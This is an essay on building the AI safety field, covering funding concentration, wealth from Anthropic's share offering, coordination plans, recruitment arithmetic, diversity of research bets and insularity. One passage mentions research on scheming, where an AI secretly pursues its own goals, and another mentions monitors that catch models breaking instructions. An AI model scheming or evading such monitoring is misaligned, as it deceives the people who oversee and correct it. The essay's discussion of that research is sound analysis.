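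Nuclear security shows the risk of relying on one large funder. The MacArthur Foundation was among the biggest private supporters of work to reduce nuclear dangers when it announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. It made final grants to soften the effect, but its former grantees had to compete for money from the few other foundations interested in the subject. A similar decision by Coefficient Giving would hurt AI safety's training programmes and independent nonprofits most. Safety teams at AI companies and government institutes have other sources of money. However, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) quotes the CEO, Alexander Berger, as saying that the government institutes have had trouble keeping staff.

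### Money from AI company shares

The field may soon have far more money. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the offer price. Many employees also plan to donate, and the company matches their gifts of shares.

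Anthropic has also pledged 5 percent of its shares, about $75 billion at the same valuation, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the fund will not pay for lobbying or political campaigns. When the company announced the fund in October, it said little about which causes or organisations would receive the money.

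Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. The founders' pledge covers charity in general, and nonprofits working on global poverty and animal welfare are also hoping for a share. If AI safety received 1 percent of the $112 billion, it would get $1.1 billion, more than seven times what Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave in 2025. Most of the money will not arrive immediately, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

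In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how much those companies are worth. Her example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and Berger says Redwood would not exist without philanthropy.

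The example fits the future better than the present. Most of the money Coefficient Giving has given away so far came from Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. But the couple also invested early in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that they had moved their stake to a nonprofit so they would not personally profit from it. Any grants funded by the stake would still depend on Anthropic's share price.

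Funding from shares in AI companies creates two risks. Researchers may hesitate to publish findings that could reduce their donors' wealth, even if no donor asks them to hold back. The money could also disappear suddenly. Effective altruist organisations lost one of their main donors in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have since learned not to depend too heavily on any one funder. Having hundreds of donors at Anthropic instead of one would protect a nonprofit if some lost interest, but not if the company's shares fell.

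## Which lessons carry over to AI safety

People in AI safety disagree about what their field needs most. Some want its organisations to coordinate better, some want to recruit many more people, and others want funders to back many independent efforts. Each idea has a successful precedent. The marriage campaign had a common strategy, Henry Manne brought law professors into law and economics, and conservative foundations backed many separate legal projects. But none of those efforts had to keep up with a technology that changes as fast as AI.

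### Coordinating the field

The Systemic Design Framework for AI Safety Field-Building (SyDFAIS, January 2025) applies Bridgespan's ideas to AI safety. It starts from a map of 247 organisations in ten categories, including funders, research groups and training programmes. According to SyDFAIS, people in the field disagree about basic assumptions and definitions, technical researchers and policy specialists work too separately, organisations duplicate each other's work, and nobody has drawn up a field-level agenda.

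SyDFAIS has seven steps. A coordinator would map the organisations, find out how they work together, and look for places where a small change would have large effects. People in the field would then agree on the future they want and consider different ways to reach it. The last two steps are to plan the changes over several years and to spread the pilot projects that work.

Under this proposal, BlueDot Impact would be the field catalyst, connecting organisations without controlling them. For example, it might introduce technical researchers to policy groups that could use their findings. BlueDot already had good relations with people who favoured different approaches, and it was considering adding teams for strategy, job placement and public communication.

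The proposal is only a sketch, done in about 20 hours as a project for one of BlueDot's own courses. Its author found no analysis of how well systemic design, the planning method it borrows, had worked in other fields, and acknowledged that the proposal lacked clear measures of success.

BlueDot Impact tried to write a plan for AI safety at about that time. In *How to construct a good AI safety plan*, its staff wrote that they had reviewed existing strategies but did not know "where or how best to start". Its *Course portfolio vision* describes more than 50 interviews with experts, who disagreed about what to aim for. Those most worried about bad actors wanted governments to control the training and use of AI centrally, while those most worried about concentrated power suggested fully decentralising training as society became better at withstanding the harm. These two approaches would undo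 each other, whereas a field-level agenda is supposed to consist of complementary ones.

BlueDot Impact now mainly trains people and gives grants. Its *About us* page describes its mission as building a workforce, and reports 20 staff, more than 10,000 people trained and $12.6 million in grants. These figures are higher than those from 80,000 Hours because BlueDot has grown quickly.

People who disagree about strategy can still share services. Kairos is testing Talent Commons, a database in which organisations share information about job applicants and former programme participants who have consented. A group that wants central control of AI and a group that opposes it could both use the database to hire a manager.

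AI safety can also change direction without a formal plan. In April 2026 Kairos published an article arguing that the field was short of generalists. Within months, MATS had decided to add a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field, and other programmes had begun training generalists. Kairos does not show that its article caused these changes. But AI safety organisations read the same arguments and share a main funder, so the field may need a catalyst less than the fields Bridgespan studied did.

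### Recruiting more people

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal argues that recruitment deserves more of the field's best people. She thinks that many of the people now joining Apollo Research, Redwood Research or Anthropic's safety teams could found or help start organisations that recruit and train others, and would do more good that way. Her reasoning, which she calls the multiplier effect, amounts to a simple product:

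Value of recruiting = recruits × counterfactual share × relative quality × years

The counterfactual share is the proportion of recruits who would not otherwise have joined the field. Relative quality compares their work with what the recruiter would have done, so a recruit who is half as productive counts as 0.5. Years is how long recruits work in the field. The result is measured in years of work as good as the recruiter's own. In Bergal's example of recruiting one equally talented friend, the first three terms all equal one, so the result is the length of the friend's career.

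Suppose an organiser gives up a year of research to run a fellowship, and 30 fellows then get full-time jobs in AI safety. The table shows two possible results.

| Case | Recruits | Counterfactual share | Relative quality | Years | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 30 | 10 percent | 0.5 | 5 | 7.5 years |
| Unfavourable | 30 | 2 percent | 0.5 | 2 | 0.6 years |

The numbers are invented, although 80,000 Hours also assumes 10 percent for BlueDot's courses. In the favourable case, the organiser gains 7.5 years of work for the year given up, while in the unfavourable case, staying in research would have been better. Both fellowships could truthfully report that 30 of their fellows now work in AI safety.

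The fellowship takes up mentors' time as well as the organiser's. If 30 mentors each spend two weeks on it, that adds up to more than a year of experienced researchers' time. In the favourable case the benefits still far outweigh the time spent, but the unfavourable case looks even worse.

The formula also omits the value of the work recruits would otherwise have done, which a full calculation would subtract. One reader of Bergal's article asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding homeless people should switch to AI safety, and said many people in that position seemed to feel pressured to do so. Another reader replied that the field needs many kinds of skill, but agreed that some people should stay where they are.

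The multiplier argument cannot apply to everyone. *Now what?* points out that if everybody recruited, nobody would do the research or policy work that recruits are supposed to join. This does not refute Bergal, whose claim is about the next few hires, but recruiting becomes less valuable as more people do it. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told her he did not know how many of these hires could start a recruiting organisation, though he thought those who could should strongly consider it. He also found it very unclear whether Redwood's approach or MATS's had done more for safety research.

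### Backing many independent bets

The case for varied approaches to AI safety is older than most of the field's training programmes. Future of Life Institute's *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017) notes that safety research has to make assumptions about future AI, such as how closely its algorithms will resemble today's. It argues that a line of research is worth having if it covers a reasonable assumption that other researchers have neglected, and defends the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's controversial work on these grounds. *Intellectual diversity in AI safety* adds that people with similar intellectual backgrounds are more likely to make the same mistakes.

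A funder gains little by paying for ten organisations if they all employ people who took the same course and believe the same things. Suppose ten projects each have a 10 percent chance of solving a problem. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If they all rely on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, that chance is only 10 percent.

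The calculation assumes that one success is enough. That may be true of a research technique that others can copy, but it is less true of political campaigns, where one group's mistake can hurt the rest. If ten independent groups each have a 5 percent chance of seriously damaging the field's reputation, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent.

The policy writer Anton Leicht nevertheless wants AI safety groups to try more political strategies, independently of one another. In *The Flood*, he argues that the main groups in Washington have committed to a single strategy of blocking weak federal laws now in the hope of a stronger one later. To do this, they have joined an alliance that includes labour unions, child safety groups and populists.

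Leicht's example is a draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have written the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law, but would have overridden many other state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht thinks this response could discourage politicians who care about safety but disagree with the alliance on other issues.

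Leicht argues in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* that safety groups are now so similar that they share the political damage when any of them gets into trouble. He would prefer many organisations, each able to speak to a different political camp. This variety would also make it harder for opponents to attack AI safety as the project of one small group.

The best argument against Leicht is that a single coalition can win where scattered groups cannot. Democrats are more likely to drive technology regulation, and they need unions and child safety groups to win elections. Leicht takes this seriously but replies that extra money achieves little once a group has won over a few politicians. He points to a Democratic primary in New York, where a candidate who championed AI safety lost despite $19 million in spending. But an opposing group spent heavily against that candidate, so the result does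 not show that money achieves little when there is no opposing spending.

### How AI safety differs from the earlier fields

Bridgespan's advice covers only part of what people in AI safety do. Farnham and colleagues left out academic study and the professions, and mainly discussed how to strengthen the links between organisations. Anti-smoking campaigners knew they wanted fewer smokers and needed to work out how to achieve that. AI safety researchers do not yet know which methods will keep very capable AI systems under control, so a shared agenda could commit the whole field to a mistake. Policy work is closer to Bridgespan's cases, because campaigners can often name the law they want.

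AI safety also has no agreed measure of progress like the smoking rate. Much of the work aims to prevent disasters that have never happened. A year without one could mean that the work succeeded, that the danger was small, or that the danger has not arrived yet. Funders can count researchers and papers, but those counts measure the field's growth, and microfinance grew enormously without solving its problem.

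Bridgespan (2026) recommends tracking changes in the field itself. The evaluators of the early mathematics grants could also look at children's test scores, but funders of AI safety would have to use narrower measures, such as how often a monitoring system catches an AI model breaking its instructions, or how many companies let outsiders test their models before release. None of these would show that the overall risk had fallen.

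The largest difference between AI safety and earlier fields may be how much time they have. The median success in Bridgespan's study of large social changes took about 45 years. One reader of Bergal's article expected AI to outperform top human experts by about 2028. If that is right, even the medium-term work that Nothmann and colleagues describe, which takes three to seven years, could finish too late. Nothmann and colleagues credit the Raikes Foundation with contributing to a 40 percent fall in youth homelessness in Washington State between 2016 and 2022, which is quick for a social-change field but might be slow for AI safety.

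Some earlier changes were much faster. Hospital ethics committees went from rare to common within a few years after a presidential commission backed them, but bioethicists had already spent more than a decade developing the ideas. A field with little time can hope for a similarly fast change if a government or a large company adopts work that researchers have already prepared. But nobody knows how much time AI safety has, and funders who assume a two-year deadline may neglect work that would be valuable in ten years.

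Tobacco companies opposed the anti-smoking campaign, whereas AI companies employ many safety researchers and can use their findings immediately. Palliative care gained a similar advantage when hospitals began to hire its specialists. But AI companies have more reason than hospitals to hide what these employees find.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes an anonymous former OpenAI employee who described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewing research before publication. Most of the reviewers' comments were about how the work would look, and researchers avoided projects they did not expect to pass review. This is one person's account, but it describes a kind of influence that a count of safety staff would not measure.

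David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the most advanced models. But Transformer notes that access varies inside companies, and that some employees report having little more access than academics. Universities also pay much less. The average stipend for a doctoral student in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

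Finally, AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. No earlier field builder had to ask whether a machine would soon do the job a trainee was learning. The reader who expected expert-level AI by 2028 thought perhaps half the people entering the field in the next year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability. That reader would therefore put less money into early recruitment.

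In the same discussion, Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the LessWrong forum, replied that most of the good that people do in AI safety comes from helping others understand the situation, and very little from their research. Another participant answered that newcomers who cannot contribute to research will struggle to find mentors. Bergal pointed out that some university students start doing useful work within a year. Her point supports recruiting even with a short deadline, but it does not support the multiplier argument's usual assumption that each recruit works a whole career. With only two useful years per recruit, the favourable fellowship in the table would produce three years of work instead of 7.5.

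### Whether funders narrow what the field studies

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other, because newcomers learn which questions matter from the same community that later judges their answers. They also say that many 2022 grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund strengthened this community's influence on how outsiders think about AI.

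*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes their study as a warning about monoculture in a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation. The worry is reasonable, but money can spread a community's ideas without funders deciding what its researchers study, and there is less evidence that funders do decide this.

Transformer gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academics who study language models complained that newcomers often rediscovered existing methods because they ignored mainstream conferences.

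Funders may have encouraged the surge, but researchers could also have chosen the subject because it looked promising. Google DeepMind has since reduced some of its work on the subject, so at least one large employer was willing to change direction. The Garland Fund's letters to the NAACP show a funder asking for changes to a grantee's plans. Nobody seems to have published similar evidence about AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, and it evidently pays for some criticism of the field it supports.

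A small community can narrow its own research without pressure from funders. Transformer describes a paper that compares studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with research on ape language about 50 years ago. The paper warns that researchers who already expect AI to go rogue may read too much into ambiguous behaviour, as some ape researchers did with their animals. Critics from other fields might catch such mistakes, but *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes a divide between AI safety and AI ethics, which concentrates on harms that existing systems already cause.

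The usual defence of this insularity is speed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said that hiring people he already knew was much easier than checking strangers. These are good reasons to publish before formal review, but not to avoid outside criticism afterwards. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that researchers share their materials publicly, document their claims so that others can check them, and disclose the results of attempts to find faults. This would take extra work, but researchers would not have to wait for a journal.

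### Whether training people speeds up AI development

Someone who learns how to make AI safer also learns a good deal about how to make it more capable. Several readers of Bergal's article worried that fellowships supply AI companies with skilled staff and shorten the time available for safety work.

One reader answered with a hypothetical example in which 10,000 people work on making AI more capable and 1,000 work on safety. If a programme trains 1,000 more people and half go to each side, the totals become 10,500 and 1,500, and the ratio improves from ten to one to seven to one. Each new person makes more difference in safety because that field is so much smaller.

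Far more MATS alumni work on safety than on capabilities, though estimates of the ratio vary. In one alumni survey, 49 percent were working on alignment or control, 29 percent were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4 percent were working on capabilities. Even without the independent researchers, the ratio of safety to capabilities is 35 to one. But a commenter from MATS said the ratio was eight to one in its longer-term career data. Alumni may move towards capabilities over time, or those who have done so may be less likely to answer surveys.

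These ratios assume that people in safety jobs do not speed up AI development. Another commenter questioned this, because methods that make today's models more reliable also make them more useful to the companies that sell them. If the methods stop working on more capable models, companies may release dangerous systems with too much confidence. This objection applies more to some safety research than to other kinds. For example, a test that reveals a dangerous ability improves a product less than a method that makes the model follow instructions better.

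The most serious criticism is that field building may have done more harm than good so far by helping to create AI companies. One reader argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, products of early efforts to interest people in extreme risks from AI. Bergal replied that anyone who blames the movement for speeding up these companies should also credit it with making people aware of the risks. She thinks that without it, the world would have faced the same dangers not much later and less prepared. She also expects new programmes to have little effect on the speed of AI development, because AI now attracts so much money and talent.

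Her point about new programmes is convincing. Her judgement of the past is much harder to test because it depends on when other people would have built similar companies and whether they would have taken safety less seriously. Habryka also thought the awareness might outweigh the acceleration, but said that some capacity building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. He would ask whether a programme mostly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI, or to jobs where they help others understand what is happening. Funders could use that test before making a grant, while the ratio of alumni is known only afterwards.

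### Whether growth lowers quality

Rapid growth could fill the field with people who are less able, or less interested in its goals, but selective programmes can turn such applicants away. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that the programme's admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's.

*There should be more AI safety orgs* makes the opposite complaint, that the field wastes talent by rejecting many excellent people. It proposes starting more organisations to employ them. That would help only if the new organisations had competent leaders, and the field is already short of experienced supervisors and managers.

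The quality of grants may suffer before the quality of applicants does. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but very few advisers can find and check suitable projects. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. The article is a recruitment notice, so it may overstate the shortage. But if it is roughly right, a few hurried people could decide which parts of the field grow.

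Bergal thinks events and training programmes can do a lot of good without being exceptional. She acknowledges that bad ones can misrepresent the field's ideas, put off potentially sympathetic people, or give power to individuals who do damage. She gives Sam Bankman-Fried as an example of someone who damaged the wider movement. She expects the benefits to outweigh such harm when thoughtful people run the programmes, which makes the shortage of experienced people more worrying.

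In October 2025, guneyulasturker, a forum user planning an organisation to build the field of AI welfare, asked what mistakes AI safety's field builders had made. AI welfare is the study of whether AI systems can suffer or have other interests that matter morally. The post, also published as *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?* (2025), praised the AI safety effort overall but cited its programmes' excessive focus on producing researchers as an example of a mistake. Kairos reached a similar conclusion six months later.

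One reply came from Eric Drexler, whose own field, molecular nanotechnology, had stalled two decades earlier. He argued that people in both AI safety and AI welfare wrongly assume that any sufficiently capable AI will resemble an animal, with a single point of view and a drive to survive. Evolution gave animals these features, but AI systems did not have to struggle to reproduce, so engineers might organise intelligence in safer ways. He thinks the field has largely neglected this possibility.

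Drexler has long promoted an alternative of his own, and one comment cannot show that the field is wrong, but his objection shows how a growing field can spread an error. Once thousands of people have taken courses based on the same assumption, that assumption becomes harder to notice and harder to abandon. *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* shaped how a generation of students discussed medical cases partly because there were hardly any other textbooks. AI welfare is still small enough for its founders to invite people who disagree about the basics before writing a standard course.

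### Sorting the lessons

Some lessons apply to AI safety with little change. Shared offices, conferences and hiring databases are useful even when the people using them disagree. Preparing for outside events also makes sense, since lawmakers who want to act after an accident will need tests, draft laws and expert advisers that already exist. The Hastings Center and the Kennedy Institute were ready in this way when the Tuskegee scandal broke.

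Independence from the people under scrutiny matters at least as much in AI safety as it did for the conservative law firms, which did badly while they relied on local businesses. Friendly contact with neighbouring professions matters too. Manne gained respectability for law and economics by spending weeks with sceptical professors, whereas cryonicists and cryobiologists became enemies. AI safety has a good chance to mend its relations with universities. Krueger says that most academics considered the subject "very fringe" until recently, but Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher, told Transformer that it is now extremely popular among students.

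Other lessons are useful only in a different form.

| Lesson from earlier fields | How it should change for AI safety |
|---|---|
| Recruit and train newcomers | Pay for supervisors and managers too, and test how many recruits would have joined anyway |
| Agree on a measure of success | Use several narrow measures, and do not treat the number of researchers as a result |
| Support a field catalyst | Let it run shared services and identify gaps without setting one agenda |
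| Back many separate projects | Choose projects that rest on different assumptions, and look harder at any that could damage the rest |
| Commit money for a decade | Make decisions quickly, promise several years of support, and keep some money for emergencies |

Coefficient Giving is already trying some of this. It says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it is giving substantially more and deciding faster. It has also launched Project Tailwind to find founders who will build institutions around AI safety problems that it says "no one owns". The project combines coordination with independent bets, because a funder with a wide view of the field identifies gaps and separate teams decide how to fill them. Its weakness is that one funder still chooses both the problems and the founders. Other donors could reduce this dependence on one funder by making their own lists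 of problems.

The marriage campaign's patience is much harder to copy. Its leaders could lose a statewide vote and try again three years later, as they did in Maine. AI safety groups that reject a weak law in the hope of a better one take a greater risk, because companies may build dangerous systems in the meantime and the harm may be irreversible.

A single strategy for the whole field would also suit AI safety poorly, because its members disagree about what they are trying to achieve. The field is unlikely to win a final victory like *Obergefell*, after which the main catalyst could close, because each more capable generation of models may bring new problems.

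People in AI safety also cannot wait for the final outcome to find out whether their strategy works. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation could change its tobacco strategy when it saw youth smoking rise, but people in AI safety will have to learn from smaller failures, such as the Hugging Face break-in, before there is a large one.
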